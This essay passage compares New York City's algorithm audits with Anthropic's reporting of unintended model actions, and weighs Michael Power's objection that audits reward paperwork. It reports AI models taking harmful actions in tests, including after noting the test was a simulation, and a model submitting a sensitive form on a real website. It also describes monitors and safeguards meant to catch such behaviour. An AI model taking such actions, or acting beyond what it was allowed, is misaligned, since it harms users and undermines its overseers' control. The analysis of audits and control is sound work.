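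In the city's register, this finding would still be open, because a fall from 80% to 30% is far from a fix. The re-test is also hard to interpret because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the exercise was a simulation.

The other controls did better. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and that one set of safeguards it ships with its public models would have blocked all three July incidents. Users of the public models are therefore better protected than the 30% figure suggests, but the underlying tendency remains and could show if those safeguards fail.

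Anthropic has added these tests to the ones it runs before releasing a model, and is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of misbehaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company considered these much less serious. As with New York City's yearly list of algorithms, a rising count of reported cases could mean more problems or better reporting.

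### Power's objection

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made a more general case against relying on audits. He argued that auditors of large organisations often examine the systems meant to control the work more closely than the work itself, because those systems leave records that are easy to inspect. Organisations respond by producing more records, which takes staff time away from the work. An audit can then reassure people because the organisation keeps good records, whether or not it does the work well.

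Much of the evidence on AI fits this description. The city can raise its closure rate by marking findings closed without fixing the problems, and the ICO could count accepted recommendations far more easily than applicants who were treated fairly. In the platform audits that Holznagel criticised, some companies had supplied the definitions that auditors used to judge them. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon collected no outcome data in their pilots.

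Re-testing outcomes is the best answer to Power's objection, because good paperwork doesn't help a fix pass. It reduced the city's closure rate from 85% to about 64%, and in *Actionable Auditing* it showed that three companies' products had improved. It also gives managers a reason to choose fixes that work over fixes that are easy to document.

But people can game outcome tests too. The city limits how many claims the system can mark as urgent, so the vendor can't pass by marking almost everything urgent. Even within that limit, a system that marked more claims as urgent would give caseworkers more to read in two days, and some families might wait longer than before. The city should also measure how many days families in urgent need wait, since that is what those families care about.

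A city can re-test by checking another 300 claims, but Anthropic can't count catastrophes to find out whether a new control prevents them. It has to rely on simulations, smaller incidents and arguments about what its models can do. Power's objection is therefore hardest to answer for the most serious risks. A better report matters more for these risks, because the people who have to decide whether to release a model have little other evidence.
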